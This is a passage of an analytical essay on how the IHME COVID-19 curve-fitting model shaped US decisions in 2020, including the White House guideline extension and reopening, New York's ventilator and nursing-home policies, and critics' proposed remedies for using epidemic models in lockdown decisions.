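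Birx wanted an extension before she had any of these figures. In a passage of her memoir quoted by Econlib, an economics website, she recalls trying to work out how to extend the first 15 days as soon as the administration had agreed to them. "I didn't have the numbers in front of me yet," she writes, but she had two weeks to get them. IHME released its model ten days into those two weeks, in time to strengthen her case.

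It is harder to tell what persuaded Trump to extend the social-distancing guidelines. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, said on 29 March that the possible number of cases had "played a role in our decision". *Experts, Trump's advisers doubt White House's 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate* (2020), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that, according to officials, a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths had convinced Trump to extend the guidelines and give up on reopening the country by Easter.

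Nobody outside the White House knew where that range came from. It appeared on a slide on 31 March, and PBS's *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll* (2020) reported that it applied even if people followed the guidelines. When Birx spoke, she gave the upper limit as 200,000 and said deaths might reach the higher figure if many more cities had outbreaks like New York's. According to the White House (2020) transcript, she credited modellers at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial.

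Two of those modellers could not account for the range. Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia said his projections did not go far enough into the future to produce such a total. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard said his group had about a day to respond and supplied numbers for a few specific scenarios. Other experts suspected that IHME was a main source of the best case, because its projection was low and Birx had mentioned it. White House officials refused to explain the range, so IHME's role remains a plausible guess.

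The expected date of the peak has a clearer connection to IHME. On 31 March Birx showed IHME's curve of daily deaths and said it gave the most detail about timing, with a peak in the next two weeks. She warned that it assumed "full mitigation". (She also said that IHME had modelled "from cases up", when in fact the team had used deaths.)

Trump had given the same two-week estimate on 29 March. When a reporter asked whether proposing Easter had been a mistake, he said no, but added that Easter might be when deaths peaked. This was an obvious argument against reopening that day, and Birx named IHME as the source for the timing. Vice President Mike Pence told viewers on 31 March that they had now seen what Trump saw when he made the decision. If he meant this literally, Trump had seen IHME's curve by then.

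Even so, the figure Trump repeated most on both days was 2.2 million deaths if the country did nothing, which matches Imperial's projection. IHME's model was probably one of several influences on him, and its March projections supported caution. Many health experts believed that reopening on 12 April could have made the outbreak worse, so any influence the model had on the decision not to reopen then was probably beneficial.

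Chin and colleagues also call the model very influential in federal decisions about intensive-care resources. Their evidence is that officials mentioned it at White House briefings, which doesn't show that it influenced those decisions. The 31 March briefing provides slightly better evidence. Trump said the government was holding back almost 10,000 ventilators for the coming surge, and referred reporters to a chart on which the country had not yet "hit the top". But he had described the same reserve two days earlier without mentioning a chart. The government had also directed more than 4,400 ventilators to New York, more than the 4,141 that IHME first projected the whole state would need.

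### Sixty thousand deaths and the case for reopening

On 8 April, IHME lowered its projection to 60,415 deaths. That evening CNN's *U.S. Coronavirus Death Toll Tops 14,000* (2020) attributed the new figure to "a White House model", although the model was IHME's. Trump soon adopted the number.

President Trump used low projections in his public argument for reopening. On 10 April he said that 60,000 deaths would be "a lot fewer than we were originally told" and that he expected a total well below 100,000. The same day he confirmed that he was setting up a council to work on reopening the country by 1 May (Good Morning America, 2020). When he presented his reopening guidelines on 16 April, he began by saying that deaths would probably come "far under even these lowest numbers", meaning the official range.

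The guidelines relied on recent observations rather than a projection. According to the White House transcript, a state was supposed to show two weeks of decline in cases and in reports of flu-like and other respiratory illness, and its hospitals had to be able to treat every patient without crisis measures. On 17 April, a day too late to shape the guidelines, IHME published its own estimates of when each state could relax its restrictions.

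Some journalists thought the model had more influence than this. A STAT article reprinted by KQED reported that the administration had used IHME's projections to develop its national distancing guidelines, and that the projections were "reportedly" influencing its plans to reopen. The first claim can only be true of the guidelines' extension, because the original guidelines came out ten days before the model. STAT also gave 240,000 deaths as the top of IHME's first projection, but that figure came from the White House.

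The most serious accusation came from Politico, which claimed in a 24 April headline that "overly optimistic" modelling had distorted the Trump team's response. Schroeder cites this report and writes that officials used the early April version of the model to make critical policy decisions. Trump extended the guidelines on 29 March, before that version existed, so Schroeder's claim can apply only to reopening.

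The briefings support a weaker version of Politico's charge. Trump used a low projection to make reopening sound safer, but a higher one might not have stopped him. He had pushed to reopen by Easter after Imperial published its projection of 2.2 million deaths. He also had another source of optimism. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by KFF Health News, Trump wanted data that would justify reopening, and a small White House team built its own econometric model. The team's leader, Kevin Hassett, was an economist with no background in infectious diseases. The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions* blamed White House economic modelling for Trump's low numbers in its headline, whereas Politico had blamed IHME's modelling.

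Birx never replaced the official range with IHME's figure. On 3 May she told Fox News that the projections had "always been between 100,000 and 240,000". Johns Hopkins had already counted 67,682 deaths when Trump raised his own estimate that evening from 60,000 to between 80,000 and 90,000. IHME raised its projection to 134,475 the next day. The August toll of about 155,000 fell within the official range, although the White House had not said what period the range covered.

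Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, told STAT she feared another misuse, that people might compare the early high projections with the later low ones and conclude that the government had prevented a catastrophe, when the early numbers had been unreliable from the start. Trump had just made that argument on 16 April, crediting the expected low toll to the government's "all-out military operation" and the devotion of the American people.

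The 60,000 figure could have done harm by reassuring some governors, who may have reopened their states sooner because of it. But neither the briefings nor the press reports identify a governor who did.

### New York's ventilators and nursing homes

In late March Governor Andrew Cuomo defended his preparations by saying, "I operate on facts and on data and on numbers and on projections." Chin and colleagues date the remark to 24 March, although the newspaper article they cite appeared on 27 March, the day after IHME's release.

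Cuomo did not base his most prominent request on IHME's model. The same article reported that he wanted up to 40,000 ventilators, nearly ten times IHME's first projection for the state and about four times the upper limit of its interval. He must have been using a much more pessimistic projection from someone else. The Navy's hospital ship also left for New York on 28 March, two days after the model came out, and the Navy can hardly have prepared it in that time.

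New York's hospitals avoided the predicted surge, and by 25 May Cuomo had lost faith in forecasting. "We all failed at that business," he said, adding that the early national experts had all been wrong. The extra beds were a reasonable precaution, but IHME deserves little credit or blame for them.

The claim about nursing homes is much more serious. On 25 March, New York's health department told nursing homes not to refuse residents solely because they had COVID-19. Chin and colleagues call sending infected patients there a major mistake, and say officials did it because they expected hospitals to run out of beds. They cite an Associated Press count from May 2020 of more than 4,500 patients discharged to nursing homes under the directive, and more than 5,800 deaths in the state's nursing homes.

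They do not name IHME as the source of the officials' expectation, though readers could easily infer a connection because the passage comes soon after their analysis of IHME's bed forecasts for New York, which were far too high in late March. The dates make it unlikely that the model caused the directive. IHME released the model on 26 March, the day after the directive. Chin and colleagues date the first forecast to 25 March, but even then state officials would have needed an advance copy and would have had to turn it into an order within hours.

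State officials did not need IHME's model to expect a shortage, since Cuomo was already working with much higher numbers. The model could have given the state more reason to keep the directive in force after 26 March, but Chin and colleagues offer no evidence that it did.

The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 5,800 deaths include everyone who died of the virus in a nursing home, and staff could bring it in as well as patients. Chin and colleagues do not estimate how many deaths the transfers caused. They also suggest that exaggerated bed forecasts may have harmed people with other serious illnesses, but the two studies they cite are about heart patients in northern Italy and the pandemic's effect on cancer outcomes, not forecasts in New York.

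### Washington, D.C., and two models from Pennsylvania

In early April Mayor Muriel Bowser of Washington, D.C., chose the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics (CHIME), built by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, over IHME's model. CHIME projected that infections would peak in July. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Popular COVID-19 Model Just Got Rosier*, IHME projected that the city's need for hospital resources had already peaked.

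CHIME is a simple compartmental model. A hospital planner enters the number of COVID-19 patients now in hospital, how fast the epidemic is growing and how much distancing has reduced contact. If distancing has lowered R from 2.4 to 1.5 and behaviour then stays the same, infections in the model grow more slowly but keep rising for months, until a third of the population has caught the virus. In Washington, that would be more than 230,000 people. If distancing has lowered R below 1, infections in the model fall at once.

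The choice between April and July therefore depended mostly on how well people would keep apart. The Free Beacon reported that IHME's projections implied that only 3% of the population would be infected, and that CHIME's were based on much less certainty that people would comply. Reported cases in the city peaked between the two dates, around the beginning of May. Bowser's choice may have led the city to prepare for too long, but if she had trusted IHME's date, she might have relaxed while infections were still rising.

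Another University of Pennsylvania model had a more direct effect on state policy. Birx said in her interview with the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that federal officials had asked a group there which combination of milder measures would work as well as shutting down the country. The group answered that reducing indoor dining, expanding outdoor dining and requiring masks would. With Pence's approval, Birx took these recommendations to Texas and then Arizona in the summer of 2020. She said that the governors adopted the measures and that the results helped her persuade others.

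This is Birx's own account of her success, and she did not say how much the measures reduced infections. But it covers every step linking a model to a decision, from the officials' question to the governors' response. IHME's early model had only one scenario, so it could not have been used to answer that question.

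## Should curve-fitting models inform lockdown decisions?

Most of IHME's critics thought curve fitting could help hospitals prepare for a surge but could not help governments decide whether to lock down. A hospital needs to know roughly how many patients will arrive in the next few weeks, while a government needs to know how many more people will die without a lockdown. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell made the fullest case for this view in *Caution Warranted*, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 14 April 2020. They supported stay-at-home orders and agreed with IHME that hospitals might run out of beds and had to plan for a surge, but they thought the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

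### Deaths with a lockdown and deaths without one

The number of deaths a lockdown prevents is

deaths without the order − deaths with the order

A state either issues a lockdown order or doesn't, so it can observe the numbers for only one of those choices, and only after it decides. Before then, a model has to estimate the numbers for both.

Deciding on a lockdown requires comparing expected deaths with and without the order, and IHME's curve could estimate only deaths with it. The 13 places past their peak that it used in mid-April had all adopted strict distancing. Even a curve that matched Lombardy's deaths perfectly would not show how many people would have died there without a lockdown. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* states that distancing had led to the peak in the 13 places. That is probably true, but data from places that all adopted distancing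 can't show it. Even if IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths was for full distancing, as Schroeder argues, the model gave no estimate of deaths without distancing to compare it with.

Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, judged purely statistical models poorly suited to estimating how well an intervention works or predicting when an epidemic will peak and whether it will return. Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch explained the problem in the STAT article that KQED reprinted. He said infections spread when there are infected and susceptible people, and IHME's curve represented neither group.

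There is a possible reply. Places locked down at different stages of their epidemics, and IHME's model used those differences, so perhaps a governor could have entered a later date and read off the cost of waiting. A rough calculation shows why this wouldn't have worked. The curve starts at the threshold death rate, D(0), so the final death rate depends only on the product of α and β:

$$p = \frac{2\,D(0)}{1-\operatorname{erf}(\alpha\beta)}$$

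In the earlier example of a state of 10 million people, deaths peak on day 21 and total 1,400. If the governor acts later and the peak moves to day 30, the projected total depends on whether the modeller holds α or αβ fixed. With α fixed, αβ rises from 2.02 to 2.88 and about 130,000 people die, far above the program's own upper limit of about 25,000 for a state of that size. With αβ fixed, which IHME's long-range fit favoured until 17 April, the total is still 1,400. The team had too few completed epidemics to tell which assumption was right.

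Researchers can use a transmission model to compare outcomes with and without a lockdown directly, by changing the amount of contact and running the model again. Suppose 100 people are infected and each round of infection takes five days. If each infected person infects an average of 2.4 others (R = 2.4), the sixth round, after 30 days, produces about 19,000 new infections. If a lockdown order lowers R to 0.9, that round produces about 53.

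But the modeller has to supply the 0.9. If the order lowers R only to 1.2, the sixth round produces about 300 infections. A transmission model can calculate the effect of a given drop in contact, but not how much a stay-at-home order reduces contact, and in March 2020 there was very little evidence on that. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) points out that the main evidence for "flattening the curve" came from 43 American cities in the influenza pandemic of 1918, where measures had cut total deaths by perhaps 10% to 20%. In Imperial's model, it notes, deaths fell from 510,000 to 20,000. The comparison shows that Imperial's figure came mostly from assumptions. It doesn't show that the figure was wrong, because, as the paper also says, influenza in 1918 is a poor guide to a coronavirus in 2020.

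Deaths without a lockdown order are also hard to estimate, because frightened people stay at home before anyone tells them to. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends the very high death tolls in models without interventions as worst cases. It adds that forecasts and behaviour influence each other, so a dire forecast can make people more careful and prevent the deaths it projected. A governor therefore needs to compare an order with voluntary caution. Imperial's figure of 2.2 million deaths is too high for voluntary caution, so subtracting IHME's 60,000 from it doesn't give the number of lives that lockdowns saved.

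Georgia's reopening shows how wrong such a comparison can be. A Massachusetts General Hospital model projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month, according to Ioannidis and colleagues, and 896 people died. If Georgians stayed cautious after the state lifted its order, that would explain part of the gap. The model was at least designed for the right question, but a governor who relied on it would have expected more than 25 times as many deaths as occurred.

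Washington State used models more successfully, or at least more modestly. *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (Etzioni, 2020), a 5 May essay by Ruth Etzioni, the Seattle epidemiologist who had criticised IHME in STAT, describes the state's decision to extend its lockdown order to the end of May. Part of the case for the extension came from models, reviewed by Governor Jay Inslee's advisers, in which infections grew dramatically if the order was lifted too soon. Etzioni thought nobody needed a model to know that lifting it would increase infections, since most people were still susceptible. But models could help estimate how much growth in infections a state could manage and how much testing and containment would offset the extra contact.

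### Objections to the data and the updates

Jewell and colleagues had reasons to doubt that distancing would work equally well everywhere. China had closed Wuhan after only 17 recorded deaths. South Korea, one of the few other places past its peak, had tested widely and isolated people early. They had also anticipated IHME's answer of adding more places as they peaked, and argued that the countries that brought deaths down first may be a poor guide to places where control is harder.

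The criticism of the death counts was weaker, at least as an argument for other models. Italy reported only hospital deaths, and in Bergamo unexplained extra deaths were several times the official COVID-19 toll. But a steady undercount lowers the curve without changing its shape. A changing undercount does distort the shape. If 100 people die every day and officials go from recording half of the deaths to recording 80%, recorded deaths rise by 60% even though the epidemic isn't growing. Early in an epidemic, reporting delays make growth look slower than it is.

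Case counts had the same problems, but worse. Holmdahl and Buckee thought models fitted to confirmed cases were unlikely to be reliable and that hospital admissions and deaths were better data, so on this point they supported IHME's choice. Leaving out deaths at home also matters less for planning hospital beds than for estimating total deaths.

Jewell and colleagues said that IHME's uncertainty ranges were already broad but should have been broader, since they left out errors in the data, in the form of the curve and in the assumptions about distancing. They suggested that IHME publish only the shaded range, without the line through the middle. The line made the projection look more precise than it was and hid how uncertain the date of the peak was.

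The projections for New York moved quickly:

| Date | Projected deaths in New York | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 10,243 | 5,167 to 26,444 |
| 30 March | 15,546 | 8,016 to 22,255 |

In the STAT article, Theo Vos of IHME replied that changes like this were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted." He was right about the central estimate, which moved about a third of the way to the old upper limit, and a forecast that never changed would not reflect new data. *Predictive Mathematical Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the critics' own JAMA article, says regular updating is one of the things that make a model useful.

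The upper limit for projected deaths in New York is harder to defend. It fell by more than 4,000 in three days while the central estimate rose by half. By late June, New York's death toll, including presumed COVID-19 deaths, was almost 9,000 above the new limit.

The national upper limit also rose from 136,401 on 5 April to 175,965 on 13 April, then fell to 140,381 on 17 April, which made it a poor basis for judging whether a revision mattered. Of the three intervals, only the 13 April one contained the August toll.

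Etzioni said in the STAT article that the team had started with so little American data that any addition changed the results a lot. She called the model's use in policy "a travesty unfolding before our eyes."

Jewell and colleagues' last complaint was that the public treated the upper limit as the worst case. The model implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus, and a higher share would mean more deaths than the upper limit allowed. At Imperial's rate of a little over eight deaths per thousand infections, IHME's March upper limit of 162,106 deaths corresponds to about 6% of Americans infected, while 25% infected would mean about 680,000 deaths. IHME could reply that its limits applied only if states kept their distancing measures, but a governor's worst case has to include the possibility that they don't.

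### Who gets the credit for a revision?

Etzioni's essay also criticizes how Murray explained the model's revisions, an objection that applies even to people who never looked at the intervals. When the projected death toll dropped from about 90,000 to 60,000 in early April, he said that distancing had succeeded beyond expectations. When it rose in May, he blamed reopening. Both times the team had also changed the model. She thinks the April explanation fed complaints that the country had overreacted, which put pressure on officials to reopen.

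Her best evidence is in IHME's May update. The team had increased the number of bell curves in its mixture to 29, so that daily deaths no longer fell "as steeply as in previous releases." (The 29 in the Kansas State slides is therefore the number of curves, not the number of locations that had peaked.) This change would have raised the projected total even if nobody had left home.

Etzioni also observed that IHME had dropped its projected safe reopening date of 28 May for Washington State, although policy and movement there had changed little through April. This is weaker evidence, since IHME had withdrawn such dates for every state.

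She complained that the headlines left out the change of method, which IHME had mentioned in its update note, and that even an experienced modeller struggled with the note. The reason for a revision matters for lockdown decisions. If the projection fell because the team replaced its hospital data or added Italian regions, a governor who hears that it fell because distancing worked will draw a false conclusion about distancing.

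### The case for using it anyway

Hospital administrators wanted predictive models in late March, and IHME had one that covered every state. Transmission models often gave results for whole populations, and IHME wrote in its preprint that few of the transmission models used for planning had projected a peak followed by a decline. It argued that planners need the most likely path and will want to prepare for the higher values around it. According to the Washington Free Beacon, IHME thought other models were more useful for "motivating action" against worst cases.

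The early record in New York somewhat supports this argument. Governor Cuomo used other projections, which assumed that infections were doubling nearly every three days. Ioannidis and colleagues quote his figures alongside those from 10 April, when intensive-care bed use fell for the first time.

| New York State | Cuomo's projections | IHME's first projection | In use on 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|
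| Hospital beds | up to 140,000 | 48,311 | 18,569 |
| Intensive-care beds | up to 40,000 | 7,667 | 4,908 |

IHME's projection for hospital beds was 2.6 times the number in use, and Governor Cuomo's was 7.5 times. Cuomo's total may include beds for other patients, which would narrow the difference somewhat. IHME's forecasts were poor, but a planner who used Cuomo's numbers instead would have done worse.

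Transmission models also depended on guesses. Holmdahl and Buckee list three things that nobody knew well enough: how long immunity lasted, how much people without symptoms spread the virus, and how often infectious and susceptible people met. Modellers often took contact rates from diaries that people had kept in other countries years before. If many infections had no symptoms, the epidemic was further along than it looked, but if few did, the peak was probably a long way off. Modellers had to choose a value for each of the three unknowns before getting any result, while IHME could avoid those choices by fitting a curve directly to deaths.

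Barry Bloom, a public health professor at Harvard, made the general case to Nautilus: "Without serious models in this epidemic, how can anyone make sensible policies?" That is a good reason to use models, but it doesn't help policymakers choose which model to use for a particular policy.

Murray defended the model on 20 April, three days after the STAT article, in Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*. He called all models flawed and described his critics as people who believed in models that projected a million or more American deaths. He offered to compare predictions with anyone over the next week or two and said that IHME's had been the closest so far.

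This does not address most of the criticism. The totals of more than a million came from scenarios with few or no controls, and Jewell and colleagues were not predicting them. They had said that the model might be adequate for short-term projections. A two-week comparison can't test a projection for August or show what would happen if a state reopened.

When the interviewer asked what he would say to furloughed restaurant workers, Murray answered that IHME's role was to help hospitals plan for the surge. But in a Quartz article published the next day, Vos said "We're now very much in the policy sphere", referring to the question of when states could safely lift some distancing measures. IHME had started publishing dates for this on 17 April. Once it began to advise on reopening, IHME could no longer fairly argue that its model should be judged only as a tool for hospital planning.

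In the same article Vos warned of "a potentially longer tail" than the Gaussian error function would predict. So IHME's own staff had doubts about the part of the curve that mattered most for reopening, while IHME was using it on its website to suggest dates. Carl Bergstrom, a University of Washington biologist outside IHME, told Quartz he didn't think it had been a bad idea to model the first wave this way, but he wished IHME had been clearer about the limits. He also worried that the reopening dates assumed successful testing and contact tracing.

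Errors in the projections could do harm even when they were used only for hospital planning. Ioannidis and colleagues quote a Tennessee newspaper on a model that projected a need for 15,500 beds on Friday 3 April and 1,232 by the following Monday. The timing suggests that the lower figure came from IHME's release of 5 April. Tennessee's hospitals later expected to lose $3.5 billion by the end of June because of limits on surgery and a steep drop in patients. The model can't have caused all of that loss, since states restricted surgery for several reasons and many patients stayed away out of fear. But preparing for 12 times too many patients costs money, and it isn't obviously the safe choice for people waiting for an operation.

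### Does one absurd answer condemn a model?

The online critic who had attacked the projection of zero deaths in New York after 20 May also proposed the rule that a model that gives a definitely wrong answer anywhere is useless everywhere. The rule came from betting on sports, where the critic would build a model and a partner who knew the sport would vary the inputs until it produced an answer that had to be wrong. They then stopped using the model until they had fixed it.

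A forecast is "definitely wrong" here if it gives an impossible probability or changes for reasons that can't matter much. It doesn't count as definitely wrong just because it turns out to be inaccurate, since unlikely things happen. A modeller can satisfy the rule by making the model return "I don't know" more often.

There were two reasons for being so strict. A gambler bets when the model's odds differ from the market's, so the bets will cluster where the model is wrong. If a model produces an absurd result in one place, its method may also be faulty in places where the results only look sensible.

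A model that fails in some conditions can still be useful in others. Newtonian mechanics gives wrong answers near the speed of light but works well for bridges. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails and by how much. At a tenth of the speed of light, its error in an object's momentum is about half a percent. Nobody had established similar limits for IHME's curve. Even its forecasts for the next few days had gone wrong, in March for most American states and in April for Italy and Spain.

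Another reply to the critic came from someone who had assumed in February and March that infections doubled every fixed number of days. Within a few months, this model would predict more infections than there are people. It still helped its user prepare, and a more sophisticated model would probably not have changed much. *What models can and cannot tell us about COVID-19* argues that a simple model is useful if it gets the large-scale behaviour right, even if some details are wrong, while a complicated model that gets the large-scale behaviour wrong is misleading. In early March the important large-scale behaviour was exponential growth, which the doubling model captured.

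Taken literally, the strict rule would also have eliminated the alternatives to curve-fitting. A standard compartmental model treats people as a continuous quantity, so it can shrink an epidemic to a ten-thousandth of an infected person and then grow it back into a second wave. That result is definitely wrong, but modellers know to ignore it when the numbers are that small, just as engineers allow for the known limits of Newtonian mechanics.

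The critic's opponents also argued that someone who has to act should use the best model available, even if it is bad. Unlike a gambler, who can decline to bet without a good model, a governor in March 2020 could not avoid deciding, because leaving schools open was also a decision.

The best model available for estimating how many hospital beds Ohio needs may not be the best one for deciding whether Ohio should reopen. IHME's model made the absurd projection that deaths would reach zero and stay there. That hardly mattered to a hospital preparing for the second week of April, but it was crucial for a governor choosing a reopening date, because the danger of reopening is that infections rise again. Rejecting every model that is definitely wrong about something is therefore too strict, but it is reasonable to reject a model for a decision that depends on what the model definitely gets wrong.

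### Proposed remedies

Jewell and colleagues wanted policymakers to look at several models, because disagreement between them reveals uncertainty that no single model shows. For example, Ioannidis and colleagues found that forecasts from eight models on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub on 3 June ranged from 2,419 to 11,190 American deaths in one week, about three weeks ahead.

The evidence that combining models also makes forecasts more accurate is less settled for cases than for deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams and found that combined forecasts did better than the others. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found no such advantage, and about two-thirds of the models it tested did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. The results may differ partly because the studies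 scored forecasts differently. The *Accuracy* study measured percentage errors in case numbers, while the *Challenges* study also scored the forecasts' uncertainty ranges, which averaging several models tends to improve.

Neither result is reassuring for someone deciding on a lockdown. In the *Challenges* study, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, which is when governments consider closures. Models can also share a bias, as Harvard CHDS's *Use and Misuse of COVID-19 Modeling* warns, and averaging them does not remove it.

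It doesn't make sense to average projections from models built to answer different questions. The mean of IHME's 81,114 deaths and Imperial's 2.2 million is about 1.1 million, which doesn't correspond to any policy that was being considered.

Chin and colleagues proposed testing models as researchers test drugs, by fixing the measures of success in advance and checking the results every day. Models that kept failing would carry less weight. A rebuilt model would have to predict new data well before it was trusted again, because a good fit to past data does not guarantee accurate predictions.

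This would have been a strict standard for IHME. No version that spring lasted four weeks before the next major change, so a four-week trial period would have kept officials from giving weight to any of them before the end of June. Perhaps that would have been good in late April, but the same standard applied to every model would have left governments with no models to use in March. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist, said in Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Making Sense of Myriad Models* that models are most useful when there is the least data to base decisions on.

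IHME's published track record, which Friedman and colleagues used, was better kept than most, but it could be used only to check projections against what had happened. If IHME had predicted deaths under lockdown perfectly for a month, hospitals would have had good reason to trust its projections, but that accuracy would not have been evidence about the effects of reopening.

Of these remedies, only scenarios address the comparison directly. IHME adopted them later in 2020 and added a "scenarios" feature to its website to help policymakers compare decisions. Scenarios need testing too, because they can be precise and badly wrong, as the Georgia projection showed. Holmdahl and Buckee suggest that readers first ask what a model is for and how far ahead it is meant to project, then what it assumes, how it displays uncertainty, which data it uses and whether it suits the place in question. Asking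 about purpose alone would have limited the use of IHME's March projections to hospital planning.

Ioannidis and colleagues go further and argue that governments should not let a model that covers only COVID-19 deaths determine whether they lock down. The revised version of their paper cites an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, and also mentions missed vaccinations and delayed cancer treatment. If governments plan for extreme numbers of COVID-19 deaths, Ioannidis and colleagues say, they should also consider extreme estimates of the harm from the measures. They accept that a short lockdown was reasonable while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but say the case for prolonging it had to depend on better data.

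The principle is sound, since even a perfect estimate of the lives a lockdown saves leaves out the harm it does. The critics' verdict on the spring is less secure. They point to largely empty hospitals as proof that the forecasts had failed, and they call it a "nightmare" that scientists might credit the lockdowns for the difference. But those hospitals were in places that had locked down. IHME's curve could not show how full they would have been otherwise, and the critics had no better way of knowing. They also wrote in June 2020, when about 450,000 people had died worldwide. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.
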